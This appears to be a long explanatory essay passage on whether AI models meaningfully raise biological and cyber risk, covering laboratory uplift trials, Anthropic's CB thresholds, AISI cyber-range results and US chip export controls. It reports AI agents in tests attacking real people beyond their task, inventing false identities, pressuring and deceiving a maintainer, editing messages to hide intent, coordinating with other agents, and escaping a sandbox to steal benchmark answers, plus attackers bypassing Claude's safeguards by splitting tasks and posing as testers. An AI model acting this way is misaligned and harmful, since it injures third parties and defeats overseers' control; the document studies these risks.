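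Real attackers would face obstacles that these novices did not. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than real work of that kind. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks or already know some biology.

The results also complicate the usual account of tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, so the researchers expected novices to find it hard without a teacher, but more than half of those with only the internet managed it. Participants did much worse than expected at assembling DNA, although much of that task is choosing the right sequences and supplies, which is a matter of information. The models often got these wrong. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the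 others, but were about as likely to request the correct ones. So on the DNA task, at least, the models' wrong answers were an obstacle that better models could remove.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the explanation is that experts and novices get different things from the same model. Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and they know which details to include. A novice in the lab may not know what has gone wrong, what to ask next or whether the answer is nonsense. Hong and colleagues think this may be why the participants in their study gained so little from AI, while trained researchers have worked with it successfully.

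Novices also use models badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using models, so people must sometimes have ignored or spoiled good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although much of the work required judging things by eye. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use would probably not have changed much.

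Text is also a poor way to teach some manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single language model. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

These explanations lead to different predictions about how much better models would help novices. If novices fail because they ask bad questions, a model that prompts them for details and flags their mistakes could help a great deal. Agents would help even more with the computer-based work, because a novice who hands over the whole task has fewer chances to make mistakes. If novices fail because they lack hands-on practice, better answers will help less, at least until video guidance improves or machines do more of the bench work.

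The laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old, chiefly the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families and several OpenAI models. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing procedures, which were among the obstacles their participants faced. The trial is still a reason not to infer laboratory ability directly from written test scores, since mid-2025 models already scored well on written tests.

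### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers now release new models every few weeks or months, so they cannot wait for an eight-week trial of each one. Anthropic instead judges before each release whether the model has crossed either of two thresholds, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2.

A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic potential and use it. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon, from design to use.

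Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In November, Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The company admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, so it assumes that its leading models have and applies the matching safeguards. The judgement is therefore compatible with the laboratory trial. Anthropic has not shown that a science graduate with Claude could build a weapon, but it no longer wants to assume that one couldn't. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several other companies recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

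The case against CB-2 rests mainly on tests in which experts deliberately tried to get dangerous help from a model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The experts found the scenarios largely feasible, but no expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

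The reviewers described Mythos 5.1 as strong at searching and summarising the literature and weak at judgement. Its plans were optimistic and its answers dismissed practical obstacles, but it readily revised the plans when challenged. Some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses. It rarely produced a new idea and tended to return to the same design however the user phrased the request. It also failed to account for how errors build up over a long project. In terms of the worked example, such a model may raise the chance of success at several stages while giving the user false confidence about the overall chance. Users who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, and novices would be the least likely to catch them.

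Anthropic has been less certain about recent models than the yes-or-no form of the thresholds suggests. In June 2026, it called the decision on Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision on that model depends mostly on its failures in exercises with people rather than automated tests. Such exercises can reveal poor judgement that a multiple-choice test would miss, but their results depend on who took part and how skilfully they used the model.

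The company published further results with Mythos 5.2, for which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two problems. Most participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for similar work with Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of these findings, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its mind. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He had earlier objected, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's revised definition of CB-2 considers only whether a model replaces scarce experts, and so leaves out other ways it might help create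 a new weapon.

There is also some evidence that people try. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unnamed users had sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, and someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. These users had models less capable than Mythos. The cases show interest in the planning stage but are little evidence of whether anyone could have completed the other stages.

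### Chatbots for novices and design tools for experts

Most of these studies concern chatbots, which anyone can instruct in ordinary language. Biological design tools are more specialised models, trained on data such as protein sequences. Some predict how a molecule will fold or behave, and others propose new molecules. Users have to know what to ask for, how to interpret the output and how to make and test the result. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots might allow more people to cause harm, while design tools might allow people who are already skilled to cause worse harm.

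A chatbot can help a novice make something that already exists and whose effects scientists already know. A design tool is most useful to someone who wants something new, but nobody knows in advance whether the new thing will work, so the testing stage becomes harder. Because Eric's virus would be new, he would need both kinds of help, and would also have to overcome the uncertainty that makes such projects difficult even for experts.

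General models have begun to do some of the design tools' work. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave Mythos 5.1 a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, and asked it to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and Anthropic concluded that the model matched the best of them. In a second test, the model predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus, of a kind used in gene therapy, would still assemble properly. Using only its own knowledge, it did better than a basic application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. Anthropic describes both abilities as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

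General models can also help trained scientists work outside their speciality. In another exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams had an expert in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts, and the best team without one beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The experts were still better at noticing small technical problems, including one the model had missed.

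A rule designed only for novices would miss this kind of help. US intelligence agencies think several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* warns that access to the most capable models could speed these up. A state programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so it is likely to get through the stages that stop most novices. Skilled users can also make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Partly for this reason, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5, the version of its model for the general public. It has since refined those safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

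## When the output does the damage itself: computer code and agents

Someone who gets a model to write a program for breaking into computers needs only a computer and an internet connection to use it, while someone who gets a model to explain how to make a biological virus still faces weeks or months of laboratory work. Computer security is therefore the hardest case for the critic who commented on Smith's essay in Noahpinion, arguing that an AI's output does no violence of its own and that governments should guard the physical making of weapons.

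### Advice, code and action

A model can contribute to an attack by giving advice, writing code that a person runs, or acting as an agent. For example, someone who wants to shut down a hospital's appointment system could use a model in any of these ways.

If the model only gives advice, it describes how such attacks usually go. The person must then find a way into this particular hospital, write or buy the software and run it. The critic's account fits this case well, because a person completes the harm and lack of skill will stop many who try, much as it stopped most of the novices in the virus laboratory.

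If the model writes working code, the person only has to choose a target, get the program to it and start it. The hospital's own computers then do the harm by carrying out the program's instructions. The distinction between information and the thing itself is hard to draw here, because the text of an attack program becomes an attack as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a written procedure for making a biological virus is not itself a virus. If the program fails, a person still has to work out why.

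An agent removes most of that work too. The person only states a goal, and if one approach fails, the agent tries another. Each output is still text, but a machine executes it within moments, and nobody has to read it first.

The same model can do all three, and anybody can write the software that turns an open-weight model's answers into actions. A person who approves every command regains some of the control that a person running code has, but only if they understand what they are approving.

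### Physical damage before AI

Smith writes that there are "tons of ways that software can cause physical damage". The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, caused such damage well before language models existed. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, by common estimates. The network it attacked had no connection to the internet, and the operators' screens showed normal readings during the attack.

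Ukraine's power grid provides two further cases. In December 2015, intruders took remote control of computers at three regional electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, an attack did the same kind of harm, cutting power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, but this time a program sent the commands to the equipment without a person working the controls.

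In all three cases, the attackers gave harmful instructions to machinery the victims already owned, so they didn't have to build equipment that could break a centrifuge or black out a city. The critic could fairly reply that physical equipment still did the damage, but a rule on the physical production of weapons would then have to cover centrifuge motors and circuit breakers, which their owners need for ordinary work.

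These attacks took considerable expertise. Officials and researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and American prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attacks on Ukraine. The 2015 intruders spent months inside the power companies' networks before opening any circuit breakers. If a model could supply that expertise cheaply, many more people could attempt similar attacks.

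### What models can do to a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well they can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the same work would take a person about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately included a route to full control.

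AISI then built harder ranges. One of them, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted no attack route in it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An American security firm helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. The protections included software that monitors each machine for attacks and a separate computer for administrators. AISI published the results on 1 December.

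| | The Last Ones (April 2026) | Zero Energy (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Small, hardened |
| Route to control | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Successful model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra |
| Complete successes | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 completed runs |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the models a goal but no hints about how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.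 AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models, which had no passwords, reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind an outer layer. A real attacker needs to get into a network, take control of it and avoid being caught. Zero Energy mainly tested taking control, which the two Astra models are now almost certain to do under these conditions.

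Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access and no human partner. AISI treats the results as a lower bound because it thinks better supporting software or a larger budget would improve them. Many real networks are also less well maintained than the test network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

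Evidence about industrial equipment is thinner. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, which focuses on the technology that runs physical processes, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way. A month later, a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Tests on real software also show improvement, but with many failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

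### Attacks that people have run with agents

The best-documented case of misuse dates from September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

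Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information labelled as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check them. Anthropic is the main source for this account, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for anyone else to verify it. Even so, this was already an attack by an agent. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but the model wrote most of the commands and the attackers' software ran them.

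The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including some by systems that connect a model to conventional hacking tools and let it plan, check results and adapt. Some of these attacks have interrupted services or given intruders a foothold. In late November, an attack disrupted the online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated that AI tools were used, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that it is still unclear whether AI helped human intruders or an agent ran the intrusion, so we don't yet know which of the three kinds of output was involved. Payments continued,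 and the department had found no evidence that customers' data was lost.

The espionage campaign and the attack on the department are evidence that agents already help people to steal and disrupt, but neither is known to have injured anyone or broken any equipment. Stuxnet is the evidence that software can wreck machinery, and nobody has publicly shown an agent being used to do this outside a test.

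### Whether a person still gives the order

A defender of the critic's view can argue that an agent is a tool like any other, and that the law should deal with whoever directs it. This fits the espionage campaign fairly well, since somebody chose those 30 organisations, but it does not fit what happened during AISI's own testing in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a routine exercise in which agents, using seven models, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose software anybody can use and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, created several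 false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the agent had used an illegitimate method to pursue a legitimate goal, although nobody had ordered an attack on the project.

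The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, and it could not be sure when they understood their targets were real. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's general-release models also have safeguards that were off in this test.

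Later experiments make it harder to blame the instructions alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attack did not fall when the researchers edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them and three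 other models in 0 to 13 per cent.

A plain prohibition worked much better with a different model. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they expressly forbade it, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But an operator has to think of the instruction beforehand, and at that lower rate a company running a million such tasks would still see about 4,000 attacks.

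In another incident that July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the intrusion lasted more than four days and reached accounts on four other services. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, according to Forkast. Anthropic blamed that case mostly on the test setup. Claude had been misinformed about its environment, which is a stronger mitigating factor than the one in the AISI case.

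All of these were tests with reduced safeguards, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. But the tests show that an agent can act harmfully without being ordered to. A law that punishes people who direct attacks would cover the spies of 2025, but not AISI's tests, in which nobody intended harm. Even when a person does order an attack, that does little to limit the damage, because the person can give the order once and leave an agent to pursue dozens of targets for days.

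### Whether the target has to be weak

An attack program can harm a computer only if it can reach that computer and the computer has the flaw it exploits, whereas a bullet doesn't depend on a mistake by its victim. This is the most useful part of the critic's case, because governments and companies can change these conditions.

The models found their own route into Zero Energy, as AISI had not planted one. Old systems never designed to connect to the internet still run parts of the energy supply, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, a summary of the NCSC's annual report. The NCSC has also said that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known weaknesses, and that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

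AI agents change the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. For decades many organisations could leave a known flaw open because few attackers had the time to find it, but an agent does have the time. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of an unprecedented rise in incidents for this reason. He did not think AI had invented new ways to attack. The NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware using AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, though the owners of the systems at risk could still repair them.

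### Finding flaws in order to fix them

AI systems that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's owners. In December 2025, OpenAI was already testing Aardvark, an agent that searches software for weaknesses and proposes repairs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers so that they could fix their software before attackers had access to a model this capable.

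A more ambitious approach is to prove that a flaw is absent. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a memory error, and having a computer check every step. The work used to be so slow that verifying one small operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which involved a company called Theorem.

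A defender who hunts for bugs and finds 99 of 100 is still exposed, because an attacker needs only one. Verification instead proves that a whole class of flaws is absent, however clever the attacker's model is. But a proof covers only the property somebody chose to prove, often under stated limits. Some of the October proofs, for example, apply to small test programs that use a library, for inputs up to a fixed size. Proofs about software also cannot stop an employee from giving away a password. The NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, two of which, deceptive messages and the misuse of genuine accounts, need no software flaw.

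Repairs also take time to reach every machine. An attacker can use a flaw on the day it is discovered, but owners have to hear of the repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it everywhere. The time they have depends partly on how long the best models stay under their developers' control, because users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI found that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones in computer security by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Restricting a new model therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can use a similar model without safeguards.

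The NCSC would eventually like agents to do much of this work. It proposes a "Cyber Shield" in which some agents look for weaknesses in British systems while others respond to attacks as they happen. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea, but warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or factory can be as disruptive as the attack. An agent with enough access to stop an intrusion could also do a lot of damage if it behaved like Mythos 5 in July.

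### Guarding the target

A government that follows the critic's advice will find no physical step in making a cyberattack that it can usefully regulate. An attacker needs a computer, but no special ingredient or machine that would distinguish them from any other computer user. The nearest equivalent to guarding the laboratory is making the target harder to attack.

Haigh's advice after Zero Energy was mostly familiar. He told organisations to take systems off the internet if they do not need to be there, repair flaws within hours instead of days, monitor continuously, protect administrators' accounts, and keep tested backups. He also said that old systems should come offline if nobody can repair or monitor them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said the tools and standards already exist and only the urgency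 is new.

Some of the best protections for machinery are physical. Ukrainian engineers restored power in 2015 by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which was possible because the equipment still had manual controls. The mechanical limits that one of Smith's readers suggested for a gas plant offer similar protection, because software cannot open a valve past its mechanical limit. Such controls work equally well against an AI agent, a foreign intelligence service and a tired operator, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether the software involved is a weapon.

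Human checks also matter. In July, one maintainer stopped the malicious code by refusing it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have stopped it if they had not been.

Hardening requires far more people to cooperate than laboratory control does, because every hospital, water company and small manufacturer owns its own targets. Many have put off the work for years because it costs money and its benefits are invisible. Hardening also leaves attackers free to move on to somebody less careful. It is therefore a poor substitute for safeguards on the models themselves, at least until the work is much further along. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the two Astras at attacking computers during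 2027, after which no developer will be able to withdraw that ability from anyone who has downloaded such a model.

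## Comparisons with chips, aircraft and factories

The critic who commented on Smith's essay also compared AI with chips and aircraft, writing that both can be used for violence but the law does not regulate them as weapons. Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument about factories. The critic is right that US law treats neither an AI chip nor a private jet as a weapon. But an American company needs a licence to sell powerful AI chips to China, and a pilot needs one to fly a jet, so a product can be strictly regulated without being classed as a weapon.

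### How the United States scores a chip

Shops sell phones to anyone, although a phone's processor would work in a guided missile. But since October 2022, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell chips for training AI models to China if the chips exceed certain technical thresholds, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, tightened them a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as making it harder for China to get technology for modernising its armed forces.

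BIS compares chips by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. A chip can often do twice as many calculations per second if each number is half as long, so speed alone would be a misleading measure. Multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. Nvidia's H100, a common chip in AI data centres, does about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers or about 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second by the bit length gives a score of about 15,840 in both cases.

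| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor in Apple's A17 Pro phone chip | 35 | 8 (assumed) | 280 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for games | 660 | 8 | 5,280 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |

Under the 2023 rule, any chip that scored 4,800 or more was controlled, and some weaker chips for data centres also needed a licence. The phone chip is far below that limit, but the graphics card was above it, so Nvidia could not freely sell the card in China, even though most people buy it to play games. BIS did not have to show that anyone had designed the card for violence or meant to use it that way. BIS regulates a physical object according to what it can do, so the rule combines physical and capability control.

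The chip rules are therefore a poor example for the critic, but they do not help Smith much either. An American can buy an H100, or rent one for a few dollars an hour, without giving any official a reason. BIS aims its controls at foreign governments and companies, whereas Smith worries about what members of the public might do at home.

The scores are precise, but policy on who may have which chip has changed repeatedly. Nvidia built the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted that chip too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for certain chips.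 One condition is that China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Sales of the most advanced chips are still banned.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can use a chip that is in another country. Chinese firms that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting looked lawful because BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

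BIS issued a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count towards the total.

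At 15,840 each, about 758 H100s would reach the limit of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. It would take about 43,000 of the phone chips to reach the same total. The leading AI developers train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, so the limit is low by their standards, but it allows a good deal of ordinary business computing.

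BIS tried to close obvious loopholes in the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The limit also covers computing rented through an intermediary, and a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive must then get permission itself (National Law Review, 2026). A data centre also can't avoid the rule by training a model and supplying that to a Chinese company instead, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators who already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs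 to an American company that meets reporting requirements. In the same document, BIS removed an earlier control on model weights that it had never enforced.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which surprised companies that had built data centres to offer them.

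BIS (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. In practice, it makes a physical control depend on information about customers. An inspector can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre but can't tell by looking at them who is renting them. BIS therefore expects data centres to find out who owns their customers, and chip suppliers to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Ownership can be hard to trace. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the investigation continues, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

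### Amodei, Huang and their interests

Dario Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China than the Trump administration does. At Davos in January 2026, he called the sale of H200 chips to China "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a fuller version of the comparison, in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings. With that detail, Amodei mocks the argument that America wins if China's AI runs on American hardware.

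When Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, in a podcast interview that April, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". He said the same logic could be used to object to selling ordinary microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. In a talk at Stanford, he called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid" and said that a billion people have Nvidia graphics chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He added that he recommends these chips to his family and atomic bombs to nobody.

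Huang is right that Nvidia does not sell finished weapons. A nuclear warhead is ready to use, while a buyer with a shipment of H200s still needs data, engineers, electricity and months of work to produce a dangerous model, and may only want the chips for something harmless, such as a better search engine. But Huang's billion customers mostly own chips for games and ordinary computers, and Amodei was objecting to the sale of data-centre chips in bulk. The TPP score is meant to distinguish data-centre chips from consumer ones.

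Both men had money at stake. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion for 2026, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers. He told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that whether the one Chinese company then near the front of the field stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), so Amodei was criticising one of his company's backers. Huang resigned in November 2026, but Nvidia's financial interest in the Chinese market has not changed.

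Huang and Patel disagreed mainly about whether China would get the computing power anyway. Huang said that China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips, has plenty of electricity and can make up the difference by connecting more of its own, weaker chips. He also said that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China already had. Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, and said that the amount also matters after training, because a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, sided with Patel and thought China's capacity to make even much worse chips was severely limited. Huang also said that the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile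 with the claim that chip sales make no difference.

Patel also noticed a tension between two of Huang's arguments. Huang said Nvidia would beat its Chinese rival Huawei because Nvidia's chips are much better, but he also said Chinese developers would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. He answered that people who cannot get the better product take the worse one. That is true, but it implies that the better product would help them.

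The record since 2022 gives some support to both. Chip controls have not kept capable AI out of China, whose developers publish many of the best open-weight models. But open-weight models trail the leading closed ones in computer security by some months, and nobody knows how much of that gap is due to chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made the controls more important. He has since listed the controls among policies that are "not enough".

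### Chips and enriched uranium

Patel also compared chips to enriched uranium, saying that it has good and bad uses and that countries with plenty of it still do not send it to rivals. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" because China can make chips itself. But it is a better analogy than finished bombs, because people use both uranium and chips to make something else.

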